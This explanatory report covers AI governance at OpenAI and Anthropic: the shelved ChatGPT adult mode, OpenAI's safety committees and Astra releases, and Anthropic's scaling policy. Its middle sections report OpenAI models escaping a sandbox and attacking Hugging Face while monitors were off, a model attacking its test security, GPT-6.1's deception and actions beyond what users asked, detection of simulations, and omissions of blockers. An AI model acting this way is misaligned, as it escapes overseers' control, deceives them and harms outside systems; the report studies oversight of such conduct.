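Semafor's *OpenAI reverses policy to allow erotica on ChatGPT* (2025) cites several people who said the remark about erotica was unplanned and had surprised the company's public relations team. None of the accounts of the announcement mentions Altman consulting the council. If he did not warn his own press office, he probably did not warn the council's outside advisers either.

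Two months earlier, an interviewer had asked Altman for an example of OpenAI resisting something that would increase growth but conflict with its long-term goals. He replied that it had not "put a sex bot avatar in ChatGPT yet", according to 404 Media. Letting adults ask for explicit stories is different from building such an avatar, so he had not exactly contradicted himself. But he had also suggested that erotica would boost growth and revenue, according to the Wall Street Journal report summarised in The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*.

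When critics attacked the plan, Altman replied that OpenAI was "not the elected moral police of the world". He compared the policy to film ratings and said the company wanted to help users achieve their long-term goals "without being paternalistic", according to Fortune (2025). Zuckerberg had reportedly also used the word "paternalistic" to dismiss concerns about Instagram's filters.

Altman had already promised the feature in a public post and given a month for its release, so OpenAI would have to break that promise to follow any advice from the council against it.

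### From a December launch to an indefinite hold

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 14 October 2025 | OpenAI introduces the council; hours later, Altman promises erotica for verified adults in December |
| December 2025 | OpenAI moves the target to the first quarter of 2026 |
| Early January 2026 | OpenAI dismisses Ryan Beiermeister, an executive who had opposed adult mode |
| January 2026 | OpenAI briefs the council on the plan, and the members unanimously object |
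| Early March 2026 | OpenAI postpones the launch again, citing higher priorities |
| Mid-March 2026 | The Wall Street Journal reports the council's objection |
| 25 March 2026 | The Financial Times reports that OpenAI has put the plan on hold indefinitely |
| 26 March 2026 | News of the hold spreads, and OpenAI tells the news agency AFP it has "nothing further to add" |

The first delay came before the January meeting. Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications business, announced the new target in December. She made the launch conditional on a system that estimates users' ages, which OpenAI was still testing in a few countries, according to TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s adult mode is coming*.

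Most public information about the January meeting comes from the Wall Street Journal's report, which other outlets summarised. The accounts agree that the council members opposed the plan, but there may not have been a formal vote. The Decoder's introduction describes a unanimous vote, but the body of the article says only that the members "unanimously pushed back", and Engadget describes a unanimous warning. Sherwood News adds that the members were "furious".

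The Decoder reported that OpenAI had already told the council's members it planned to proceed despite their concerns. The members could still comment, but OpenAI had made its decision. It overruled the council rather than bypassing it, since it had heard the objection before continuing with the plan.

OpenAI planned to limit adult mode to text, with no erotic images, audio or video, and a spokeswoman described the result as "smut rather than pornography". She also said the company would encourage users to seek relationships in the real world, according to Tangermann's *Details Emerge About OpenAI’s “Adult Mode”*. These limits may reflect advice from the council or from staff, but the published accounts do not connect them to either.

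In early March OpenAI postponed the launch again. A spokesperson said the company wanted to focus on work that mattered to more users, such as improving ChatGPT's intelligence and personality, according to Engadget's *OpenAI is reportedly pushing back the launch of its 'adult mode'*. OpenAI still intended to release the feature, and Tangermann wrote in mid-March, citing the Journal, that the company hoped to do so in about a month.

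### The dismissal of Ryan Beiermeister

Beiermeister, OpenAI's vice president of product policy, had opposed adult mode inside the company. OpenAI dismissed her in early January after a leave of absence, according to the Wall Street Journal story carried by The Currency. The company told her it was for sexual discrimination against a male colleague, an allegation she called "absolutely false". OpenAI said she had made valuable contributions, and TechSpot reported that the dismissal was not due to any issues she might have raised.

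The timing does not show which account is right, because Beiermeister would have been a known critic of the plan whether or not the complaint against her was sound. The only date reported for the council's briefing is January, so it is unclear whether she left before or after it. Colleagues who shared her doubts may have become more cautious after she left, even if her opposition had nothing to do with her departure.

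### Emotional dependence

The council's first argument was that erotica could make both adults and children unhealthily dependent on ChatGPT. One member pointed to users who had died by suicide after forming intense bonds with the chatbot, and said OpenAI risked creating a "sexy suicide coach". OpenAI's own employees also worried that people might use the feature compulsively, drift towards more extreme material, or let it displace their real relationships.

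Better age checks would not address this danger. As OpenAI had learned from the April 2025 GPT-4o update, favourable user ratings would not show that the feature was safe either, because a person can enjoy a conversation that is making them more isolated.

However, the evidence for the argument was incomplete. ChatGPT's rules did not allow erotica when those users died, so their deaths suggest that people can become dangerously attached to a chatbot without it, but do not show how much erotica would add to the danger. About one in five American adults has used AI to simulate a romantic partner, according to a figure from Brigham Young University's Wheatley Institute cited in Axios' *AI distances itself from adult content that once drove the tech revolution* (2026). If OpenAI refuses to serve these people, some may go to smaller, less careful companies.

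One reason OpenAI gave in March for waiting was that there was not yet enough "empirical evidence" about the effects of erotic chats and attachment to AI, according to Engadget's *OpenAI drops plans to release an adult chatbot*. Zuckerberg had treated a lack of data on Instagram's filters as a reason to go ahead. The council did not have to supply the kind of data he wanted, at least once OpenAI had other reasons to stop.

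### What a 12% error rate means

The council's second argument was that minors would find ways to get into adult mode. The Journal reported that OpenAI's age-prediction system had at one point classified 12% of minors as adults. ChatGPT had about 100 million users under 18 each week, so the simplest calculation is:

100 million × 0.12 = 12 million minors classified as adults

The 12 million figure assumes that the system assesses all 100 million and makes mistakes at the same rate across the whole group. It does not mean that 12 million children would have read erotica every week. It also assumes that the rate would have stayed at 12% until launch, although OpenAI was still working on the system.

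The calculation counts the minors who would pass the age estimate, though many of them might never ask for explicit material. If one in ten did, the number would be 1.2 million a week. A second check could reduce it further. Business Today (2026) reported that the feature would probably require users to verify they were over 18, but according to The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026), OpenAI relied on age prediction instead of hard identity checks. It is therefore uncertain how much protection the launch version would have had.

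The figure could also be too low. It covers mistakes by the system, whereas the council was worried about teenagers who set out to deceive it. Even a very accurate system might classify a 15-year-old using a parent's account as an adult.

The Financial Times gave a different figure, an error rate of more than 10%. The Next Web took this to mean that the system could misclassify about one in ten of all users, which is different from one in ten minors. ChatGPT had 900 million weekly users, according to Axios' *What OpenAI's erotica retreat really means* (2026), and 10% of them would be 90 million people. Most of these could be adults mistaken for teenagers, an error that would annoy them but would not expose any child to erotica.

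After OpenAI introduced its age-detection system worldwide, adults complained that it had misclassified them as minors, according to TechRadar's *ChatGPT's new age-detection feature is misfiring*. These complaints do not show that fewer minors were getting through, because a system can misclassify both adults and minors.

OpenAI responded that its system performed to industry standards and that no such system could be foolproof. Both points may be true, but an error rate that is tolerable on a small website can be unacceptable on ChatGPT. At a 12% error rate, a site with 50,000 underage users would misclassify 6,000 of them as adults. OpenAI would have had to cut its rate to 1% to reduce the number of misclassified minors on ChatGPT to a million. The council was right that minors would get through, and the disagreement was over how many the company should accept.

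### Why OpenAI stopped

The Financial Times reported that OpenAI employees had questioned whether erotica fitted the company's mission of benefiting humanity. One senior employee left partly because of the issue and told the newspaper that AI "shouldn't replace your friends or your family". People inside the company had also discussed scrapping the project.

The engineers also had trouble making the models produce sexual content reliably, because they had trained earlier models to avoid it. When they used training data that included sexual material, the models also generated scenes of incest and bestiality, which were hard to filter out.

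Two people told the Financial Times that some investors had asked why OpenAI would risk its reputation for a product with "relatively small upside". The investors had recently seen a scandal at OpenAI's rival xAI, whose chatbot Grok had generated sexual images of real people, including children. OpenAI also faced at least eight lawsuits alleging that ChatGPT had contributed to users' deaths, and it listed them among its top business risks in a document for investors. The Next Web's interpretation is that the investors' objection may have been decisive, but the Financial Times does not quote its sources as saying this.

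OpenAI was also cutting back on consumer products. It shut down its video app, Sora, the same week and was scaling back shopping inside ChatGPT. The company wanted to focus on tools such as coding assistants and drop what it called "side quests". It was preparing for a possible stock market listing as early as the fourth quarter of 2026. Gus Hurwitz, a technology policy scholar at the University of Pennsylvania, told Axios that he would see the retreat first as "simply a pure business decision".

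Hurwitz's explanation fits the dates better than the idea that the council stopped the launch by itself. OpenAI was still planning to release adult mode about two months after the members objected. By late March, the company's priorities had changed, even though the members' advice was the same. The council's concerns also cannot explain why OpenAI closed Sora and pulled back from shopping at about the same time.

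The best evidence for the council's influence is the reason OpenAI gave for the hold. The company said it would do long-term research on sexually explicit chats and emotional attachment before making a product decision, which directly addresses the members' first argument. But OpenAI's employees had raised the same concern, and a company with unhappy investors has an obvious motive to attribute a retreat to research.

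Publicity may have given the objection more weight. OpenAI put adult mode on hold less than two weeks after the Journal reported the objection, and "sexy suicide coach" was a damaging phrase for a company facing lawsuits over suicides. Axon, too, had backed down only after its advisers' opposition became a public embarrassment. But OpenAI had several other reasons to drop adult mode before the Journal's story.

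Some headlines gave the council more credit than the reporting supports. The Next Web's headline attributes the hold to a revolt by staff, investors and advisers, but its article quotes the "suicide coach" warning that the Journal had already reported. The Decoder's *OpenAI halts "Adult Mode" as advisors, investors, and employees raise red flags* also combines the Journal's findings with those of the Financial Times. AFP's account of the Financial Times report, *OpenAI shelves plans for erotic chatbot* (2026), mentions staff and investors but not the council. The Journal's report establishes that council members objected, but neither newspaper's findings, as other outlets relay them, show that OpenAI stopped because of their objections.

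The council was most likely a secondary reason that OpenAI shelved adult mode in 2026. It put a serious objection on record, which made a launch more embarrassing once the press learned of it, but investors' doubts and technical problems would probably have led OpenAI to shelve the feature anyway. If adult mode had been cheap to build and popular with investors, the objection would probably not have stopped its release, since OpenAI had already told the council's members that it would go ahead.

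### After the hold

OpenAI did not cancel adult mode permanently. According to *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026), an article in the Brazilian newspaper Crítica, OpenAI was still studying how to offer erotic content to adults in September 2026, but the feature had no launch date and ChatGPT's restrictions on such content remained in place.

In August OpenAI had introduced a separate version of ChatGPT for users it identifies as 13 to 17. This version has tighter limits on explicit sexual content and is not allowed to suggest that it has personal feelings for the user (Elgan, 2026, *OpenAI built a safer ChatGPT, just not for you*). For teenagers, these rules address both of the council's concerns, but they protect only those whom OpenAI correctly identifies. Adults can still become dependent on the ordinary version.

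## OpenAI's safety committees and the Astra models, 2026

The Safety Advisory Group (SAG), made up of employees, and the Safety and Security Committee (SSC), made up of directors, have a formal role when OpenAI releases its most capable models. The company's wellbeing council had no such role in the decision on adult mode. In August 2026, OpenAI slowed the release of GPT-6 Astra because of the model's hacking ability. In September, it cancelled the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, because of its behavior in tests. OpenAI has explained both decisions in some detail but has revealed very little about either committee's role in them.

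### Who decides under the Preparedness Framework

The Preparedness Framework covers three kinds of danger: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that accelerates AI research. In each case OpenAI is concerned with "severe harm", meaning that thousands of people die or suffer grave injuries, or that the economic damage reaches hundreds of billions of dollars. Excessive flattery of users falls well short of that, which may be why OpenAI's explanation of the sycophantic GPT-4o update did not mention the SAG.

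OpenAI expects members of the SAG to weigh all the available evidence when they judge whether a model has crossed a capability threshold, including how reliable the tests are, rather than rely on a test score alone.

The SAG can then only advise OpenAI's leadership, meaning the chief executive or a person he designates, on possible next steps and any applicable risks. Leadership makes "all final decisions, including accepting any residual risks". The SSC can review decisions and require reports from leadership. Where necessary, "the Board may reverse a decision" or order a different course.

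OpenAI's leadership can reject a warning from the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) or make a decision without the group. OpenAI records the SAG's reasoning, and employees can ask for a summary of its recommendation. Under its separate Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI also writes down why it considers the remaining risk acceptable. But leadership does not have to publish an objection it has rejected. The Safety and Security Committee (SSC) could demand an explanation if it learned of the disagreement.

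The Preparedness Framework also lets OpenAI relax its safeguards if another developer releases an equally dangerous model without comparable ones. OpenAI must first judge that this would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and it must announce the change and remain more protective than the other developer. OpenAI did not use this exception to justify releasing Astra.

### How the SSC gained a veto

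OpenAI's board formed the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) on 28 May 2024. It named four directors, including Altman, to lead the committee and added five of the company's technical and policy experts (OpenAI, 2024). Altman and the five experts, six of the nine original members, worked for the company they were supposed to oversee. The committee could only make recommendations to the full board, and its first task was a 90-day review of OpenAI's safety processes. Jan Leike had just resigned, complaining that OpenAI neglected safety, and Fortune (2024) suggested that his criticisms could bring scrutiny to Altman's role on the committee.

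After the review, the board reformed the committee. In September 2024 Zico Kolter became its chair and Altman left. The other members were Adam D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer site Quora; Paul Nakasone, a retired general; and Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony. OpenAI said the committee would oversee launches "along with the full board" and have "the authority to delay a release until safety concerns are addressed".

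A year later, two state governments gave this authority a firmer legal basis. OpenAI began as a nonprofit, and in 2025 it wanted to turn its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated social purpose. The attorneys general of California and Delaware oversee charities and could have objected. Delaware's attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

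In a 2025 agreement with the California Attorney General, OpenAI confirmed that the SSC can "require mitigation measures—up to and including halting the release of models", even if a model is within the applicable risk thresholds. OpenAI also promised a contract that would give the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. On these issues, the company's own directors must consider only OpenAI's mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, not shareholders' financial interests.

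Kolter told O'Brien that the agreements largely confirmed powers the committee already had. But they also made those powers harder to remove. OpenAI must notify California's attorney general before any material change to the SSC's authority, and a San Francisco court would hear disputes over the agreement. Robert Bartlett, a Stanford law professor, thought the committee would have a "pretty active role" under the deal, according to KPBS (2025).

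### How the SSC has used its power

Kolter declined to say in November 2025 whether the SSC had ever held up a release. In May 2026, he testified at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit that the committee had twice "formally requested a delay of models" and that its requests for information or more data had caused delays on many other occasions. He added that nobody had pushed back. The exchange appears in a review of OpenAI's governance by Not For Private Gain (2026), a group critical of the company's restructuring.

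This testimony is the best public evidence that a safety body has delayed releases at OpenAI. It also describes influence that seldom becomes public, since a committee can delay a launch by asking for one more test, without formally objecting. But outsiders do not know which models the SSC delayed, for how long, or why. If the delays lasted only a few days, the lack of pushback is not very informative. The delays also happened before the Astra decisions, so they do not show what the committee did about those models.

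Not For Private Gain doubted that the SSC was independent enough. In early September 2026, all of the nonprofit's ten directors except Kolter also sat on the company's board. The same people could therefore approve a plan as company directors and then have to scrutinise it for the nonprofit. Some also had business ties to OpenAI. D'Angelo's company, for example, runs the chatbot platform Poe, a major OpenAI customer. The state agreements required a second director to serve only on the nonprofit's board by late October 2026.

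The committee may also lack the resources to investigate for itself. Its members are part-time, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the nonprofit employed anyone to help them oversee the company. Nathan Calvin, one of the review's five authors, told O'Brien in 2025 that he was "cautiously optimistic", particularly if Kolter's group could hire staff. At the Musk trial, Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, said the company "ensures safety" and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization". Without its own staff, the SSC has to rely largely on the company's employees to tell it what has gone wrong.

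On 9 September 2026, Paul Christiano announced that he was joining the SSC and the nonprofit's board. He is a former OpenAI researcher who works on alignment, the problem of making AI systems behave as people intend. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), he estimated a 4% risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI within one year, and a 15% risk within three. He described these numbers as subjective beliefs, not the output of a precise model.

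Christiano did not think the AI industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. He wrote that his appointment was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices, and that the world should judge the company by "externally verifiable behavior and results". If he serves only on the nonprofit's board, he would be the second nonprofit-only director the states required. OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra six days before his announcement.

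### The Hugging Face incident

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two models it was testing had escaped from a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had already released. The other was an unreleased model, not Astra, that the company has since deactivated, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model’s advanced cyber features*.

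OpenAI had missed several warning signs. As Not For Private Gain recounts, staff noticed in May that agents in separate sandboxes were exchanging messages, but did not understand the significance. On 27 June, employees responding to suspicious activity traced it to a cybersecurity test and advised that stopping the test "was not required". Agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, and OpenAI patched it and resumed cybersecurity testing three days later. About 700 agents later took part in the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI took a week to realise that its own models were responsible.

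OpenAI had switched off its production safeguards as part of the testing procedure, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*. The company also acknowledged that its monitors for models' reasoning had not been running on these tests.

A committee that reviews models before release had little chance to prevent this, because OpenAI was not preparing to release anything. The Preparedness Framework does cover some systems that only employees use, but the advice to let the test continue came from staff handling an alert. OpenAI later said that the SSC would oversee its investigation. Not For Private Gain could not establish whether anyone had told the committee about the earlier sandbox failures. If nobody had, the SSC's veto over releases did not protect against a danger that arose inside the company.

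### GPT-6 Astra

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 7 August | OpenAI announces that it cannot rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra |
| 18 August | It reports a two-week training pause and says its largest planned run is still on hold |
| 28 August | It restarts that run |
| 1 September | It rates Astra Critical for cybersecurity |
| 3 September | It releases GPT-6 Astra |
| 28 September | It confirms that it will not release GPT-6.1 Astra |
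| November | It releases GPT-6.2 Astra |

After a few days of evaluations, OpenAI concluded on the night of 6 August that Astra might have reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, and it told the public the next day. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent.

OpenAI was already slowing down because of the Hugging Face incident. It had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, including some training for Astra, while it made its research systems more secure. It kept its largest planned run, for future versions of Astra, on hold longer. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says the changes caused "great cost and delays" to the company's research.

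The same post described a new system for monitoring the training and testing of OpenAI's most capable models. If the system detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. In June, by contrast, staff had let a suspicious test continue. OpenAI estimated that the monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the work it checked.

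By 1 September OpenAI had enough evidence to give Astra a definite Critical rating, its first for any model. OpenAI reported in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model had scored 100% on a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that Astra might have seen these flaws in training, so it built a second test from 20 serious flaws made public more recently. Astra far outperformed GPT-5.6 Sol on this test, and found and used two previously unknown flaws while taking it. In tests run by experts, Astra broke out of a well-protected web browser and took control of the computer running it.

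OpenAI trained Astra to refuse more requests for help with cyberattacks and added monitors that can stop the model if it appears to be doing something unauthorised. It also limited the most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers, including the US government and organisations that protect critical infrastructure. According to Forlini, OpenAI sees sales of its models for cyberdefence as a critical source of revenue, so these limits probably had a commercial cost.

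In tests designed to trick the models into helping with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI relied on other protections, such as automatic filters and restrictions on risky accounts, to catch the rest. The company also built a test, based on the Hugging Face incident, in which a model could cheat by attacking the security systems around it. GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56% of tests without its usual safeguards, while Astra never did. OpenAI acknowledged in its *Safety overview* (2026), published on release day, that Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than its predecessor's.

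Six days after the model's release, OpenAI added a warning to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that an absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings". On 28 September the UK's AI Security Institute reported that GPT-6 Astra had carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations at a higher rate than earlier OpenAI models, although it often appeared to detect that it was in a simulation. OpenAI had called Astra its "most aligned model to date". The institute's finding suggests that OpenAI's tests gave too favourable a picture of the model, though it does not prove that releasing Astra was a mistake.

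### What the threshold and the committees contributed

According to an OpenAI spokesperson quoted by Forlini, Astra was late because the company paused its work after the Hugging Face incident and then spent longer checking that the launch was safe. By this account, the incident would have delayed Astra even if OpenAI had never set a Critical threshold. The threshold probably lengthened the delay. It also gave OpenAI a reason to protect Astra more strictly than its other models. For example, after 7 August the company began monitoring Astra whenever it used tools, not only during training and testing.

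On 1 September OpenAI wrote that Astra's safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm for release". Under the Preparedness Framework, the SAG is responsible for making that finding, and the chief executive accepts or rejects it. But in its four main posts about Astra, from 7 August to 3 September, the company attributes each step to "we" and mentions neither the SAG nor the SSC. Both may have done what the rules require, but readers cannot tell from the posts whether the SAG recommended release, whether Altman agreed with it, or whether the SSC asked for any of the delay.

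It is also debatable whether OpenAI followed its own rule for Critical models. The framework requires the company to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI had said it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. Not For Private Gain pointed out in September that OpenAI had not done so. The group argued that OpenAI should have been taking Astra's safeguards from an existing standard instead of improvising them.

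In OpenAI's defence, it published a list of security controls on 7 August, which could be called the missing standard, and paused the work on Astra that did not meet them. Stopping all work on Astra would also have made the new safeguards hard to test, and until 1 September the company had said only that the model might be Critical. OpenAI told reporters on 18 August that it was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

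Even on this generous reading, OpenAI wrote the standard after building the model, while preparing to sell it. A standard written earlier would have been harder to tailor to the safeguards the company already had. The threshold worked well as a warning, since it led OpenAI to slow down and explain itself within a day, but it was less effective as a limit because OpenAI had not decided beforehand what would make a Critical model safe enough to release.

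### GPT-6.1 and GPT-6.2

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. On 28 September, The Wall Street Journal reported that the company had scrapped the launch, and OpenAI confirmed it the same day. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said the model had shown high levels of deception. According to Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, it was also willing to go beyond what users had asked without checking with them.

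Some news organisations described the decision as a delay and others as a cancellation. NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026) called it a delay, while CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* reported that the company had chosen not to release the model. Both descriptions have some basis. According to Jackson's *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (2026), OpenAI gave up GPT-6.1 as a product but said it would keep using the same underlying model to build later versions of GPT-6.

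OpenAI's stated reasons concerned the model's behaviour, not a new level of dangerous ability. The Preparedness Framework can still apply, because one safeguard it suggests for highly capable models is evidence that they follow instructions and do not deceive people. The SSC could also have stopped the release under the 2025 agreements, whether or not GPT-6.1 had crossed a threshold.

No public account shows that the SSC did so, or that the SAG recommended it. NPR attributes the concerns to OpenAI's researchers, and Jain explained the decision. The simplest explanation is that her staff reported bad results and executives accepted them. In that case, the SSC may only have needed to agree. Christiano, who had announced his appointment 19 days earlier, may have argued against the launch, but nothing published connects him to the decision.

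The cancellation is still one of the clearest examples of safety staff influencing a launch. OpenAI had planned a release month and had test results before it made the decision, and a named official explained why the model had failed. The company had kept to its launch date for GPT-4o in 2024 and had released the sycophantic update in 2025, but this time it cancelled the launch. The test results were probably more persuasive than the testers' vague unease in 2025 because the results identified a specific fault in the model.

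Circumstances also made the launch easier to give up. OpenAI already had a new model to sell, having released GPT-6 Astra less than four weeks earlier, and it was under political pressure over rogue agents. But the news came a day before DevDay, OpenAI's event for software developers, and Jackson noted that some users were promising to switch to Anthropic. He expected people to call the announcement a publicity stunt, though he pointed to signs that investors were reacting badly to talk of unsafe models.

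OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. In *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), the company reported that the model scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated office work. But in two tests it more often failed to mention what had blocked its work, such as a missing file. Extra instructions in OpenAI's coding tool substantially reduced these omissions. The system card, as quoted by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, also recorded more signs that the model knew it was being evaluated, which makes good test results less reassuring.

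### Should a company decide alone?

Supporters of capability thresholds can take much encouragement from these decisions. OpenAI wrote its current definition of Critical hacking ability in April 2025, about 16 months before Astra came close to it. Staff did not have to persuade executives in August 2026 that such an ability mattered, because the company had already committed in writing. By contrast, two Google reviewers who wanted to block Bard in 2023 had no comparable rule to cite. Axios reported that OpenAI's August announcement could be the first time a leading AI developer had committed to slowing one of its own models over cybersecurity concerns.

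OpenAI did not stop building more capable models, however. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that both OpenAI and Anthropic were slowing some releases but neither was stopping. OpenAI restarted its largest training run on 28 August, three weeks after it first warned about Astra.

Jackson thought OpenAI had probably been right to cancel GPT-6.1 but found it "incredibly worrying" that the company was the one making the decision. He distrusted OpenAI in particular because it had repeatedly failed to contain its own models and had apparently waited weeks to tell Australian officials that its agents had accessed government medical data. More broadly, he argued that every AI company gains financially from having the best model on the market, and that even if OpenAI remains careful, its competitors may take advantage of its delays. He wanted governments to assess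 models and decide whether they are safe enough to release.

There are reasonable arguments for letting OpenAI make this decision itself. Its staff see the test results first and understand the model best, while a government reviewer would need access, expertise and enough independence to resist political pressure. In August 2026 the Trump administration was still working out how to evaluate models before release, so waiting for an official decision on Astra might have taken a long time. A White House official said OpenAI had voluntarily told the administration about the delay.

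But these replies only support letting the company make the first decision. The SSC is supposed to provide the second opinion, and on paper it is well suited to this because it can halt a release and its members may not consider profits when they decide. In practice, nearly all of the nonprofit's directors also help run the company, and the committee appears to have no staff of its own. It also depends on employees to report bad news, and some may have become more hesitant to do so after OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in October for reasons the three dispute.

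Jackson's objection is therefore stronger than the two Astra decisions might suggest. OpenAI held back both models when its own evidence supported caution, but outsiders cannot tell whether the SSC would have stopped the company if executives had wanted to go ahead. Kolter's testimony that the committee had obtained delays before gives some reason to think it might have.

More disclosure would help settle the question. Not For Private Gain asked OpenAI to explain when and how the SSC had used its authority in the first annual mission report that the state agreements require. It also asked for the wording of the contract that gives the committee its approval right. OpenAI could publish both without revealing anything about how its models work.

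## Anthropic's scaling policy, its trust and its decisions to hold back

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can halt a release even if the chief executive wants to go ahead. At Anthropic, two executives decide on ordinary releases under a Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), which the company wrote and had revised seven times by May 2026. Anthropic also has a Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), whose members choose most of the company's directors but do not approve models. Since 2025 the company has put stronger safeguards on one model, kept another from the general public and delayed the training of a third. The policy required the first step, but the other two look like executives' own decisions.

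### Who can stop a release

The two executives are the chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the Responsible Scaling Officer. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and the chief science officer, took the second role in October 2024. Because they decide together, either can presumably hold up a launch by refusing to agree. But Kaplan would have to oppose his own chief executive, and he would be judging models he had helped develop.

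The directors hear about the decision after the executives have made it. They could still reverse it or dismiss Amodei, and the law gives them some protection if they do. As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic must balance stockholders' financial interests against its public purpose and the interests of people its conduct affects, according to the *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) it filed before selling shares to the public. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit Trust* argued that the board could dismiss the chief executive and win in court even if it openly expected shareholders to lose a great deal, provided it had properly considered their interests.

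The board usually doesn't have to approve a launch, which goes ahead if the board does nothing. The exception is when the case for release relies heavily on comparisons with other developers' models.

Employees can report a breach of the policy. Under the version in force in April 2025, reports went to the Responsible Scaling Officer, who might have helped make the decision in question. Anthropic said employees could report anonymously. In February 2026 the company added more channels and a way to ask informally whether something might be a violation. In March it published the new reporting rules, which also cover retaliation. These channels are useful when Anthropic breaks its policy, but much less so when an employee thinks a model is dangerous and the policy permits its release.

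### The trust and the founders

According to Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, the company designed the trust as an independent body of five people with no financial interest in Anthropic and with backgrounds in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) explains that the trust holds a special class of shares (Class T), which at first let it elect a growing number of directors. The trust can now elect and remove a majority of the board. Class T shares generally carry no other votes.

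*Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) describes the board as it stood in early October 2026, before the share sale. The trust controlled four of the seven seats, but one of the four was vacant. Amodei, his sister Daniela Amodei, who is Anthropic's president, and a director elected by investors held the three seats the trust did not control. Because the chief executive broke ties, Amodei would have won if all three of the trust's directors had opposed a launch and the other three had supported it.

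Through a company they own, Anthropic's seven co-founders also hold a single share that carries 50.1% of the votes on general stockholder matters, including the election of the directors whom the trust does not choose. The two people who decide on releases, Amodei and Kaplan, are both co-founders. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded from the filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, and that the trust will run Anthropic only once enough founders have left. He thought the trust looked like a good governance body but not an AI safety body.

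His description fits the trust's formal role, which Anthropic says is to select directors and advise the board and leadership. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a Wall Street Journal report in German, goes further, describing the trust as able to stop company decisions. That may be true of some corporate matters, but the RSP gives the trustees no general power to approve or reject a model. The trust's governing agreement is not public, so outsiders can't check what else it allows or how shareholders might dissolve the trust.

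The trust's role in safety has grown a little. Since April 2026, the trustees can request an outside review of Anthropic's risk reports, approve the company's choice of reviewers, and must receive regular briefings, according to Anthropic (2026). This makes them more likely to notice a bad decision, but they could reverse one only by persuading the directors to act or replacing them with people who would, and a model could be on sale long before that.

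### Stronger safeguards for Claude Opus 4

Earlier versions of the RSP sorted safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASL). Anthropic's 2024 models needed only the ASL-2 standard. A model that crossed certain capability thresholds, such as the ability to help people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, would need the ASL-3 standard, which protects against both misuse and theft of the model.

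Anthropic described the ASL-3 protections it was building in October 2024. It planned four layers of defence against misuse:

- Customers would get the standard safeguards unless Anthropic had vetted them and their reasons for needing looser ones.
- Automated classifiers would check requests, and would check answers while the model was still writing them.
- Slower monitoring would look through conversations afterwards, perhaps with a cheap model flagging suspicious ones for a stronger model to analyse.
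- A rapid-response process would find and patch "jailbreaks", the tricks people use to get around safeguards.

To prevent theft, more than one person would have to authorise access to the model's weights, the numbers it learns in training.

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections on 22 May 2025. It had ruled out that earlier models crossed the weapons threshold but could not do so for Opus 4, although it had not established that Opus 4 crossed it. Claude Sonnet 4, a less capable model released the same day, stayed at ASL-2.

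Doubt was enough to trigger the safeguards because of the policy's wording. Under the text in force that month, according to Anthropic, a model could stay at ASL-2 only if its capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds. Anyone who wanted to launch Opus 4 with ordinary safeguards would therefore have had to show that it fell well short of the threshold, and safety staff did not have to prove that it was dangerous. In the dispute over Instagram's cosmetic surgery filters, Mark Zuckerberg had instead put the burden of proof on those who wanted restrictions.

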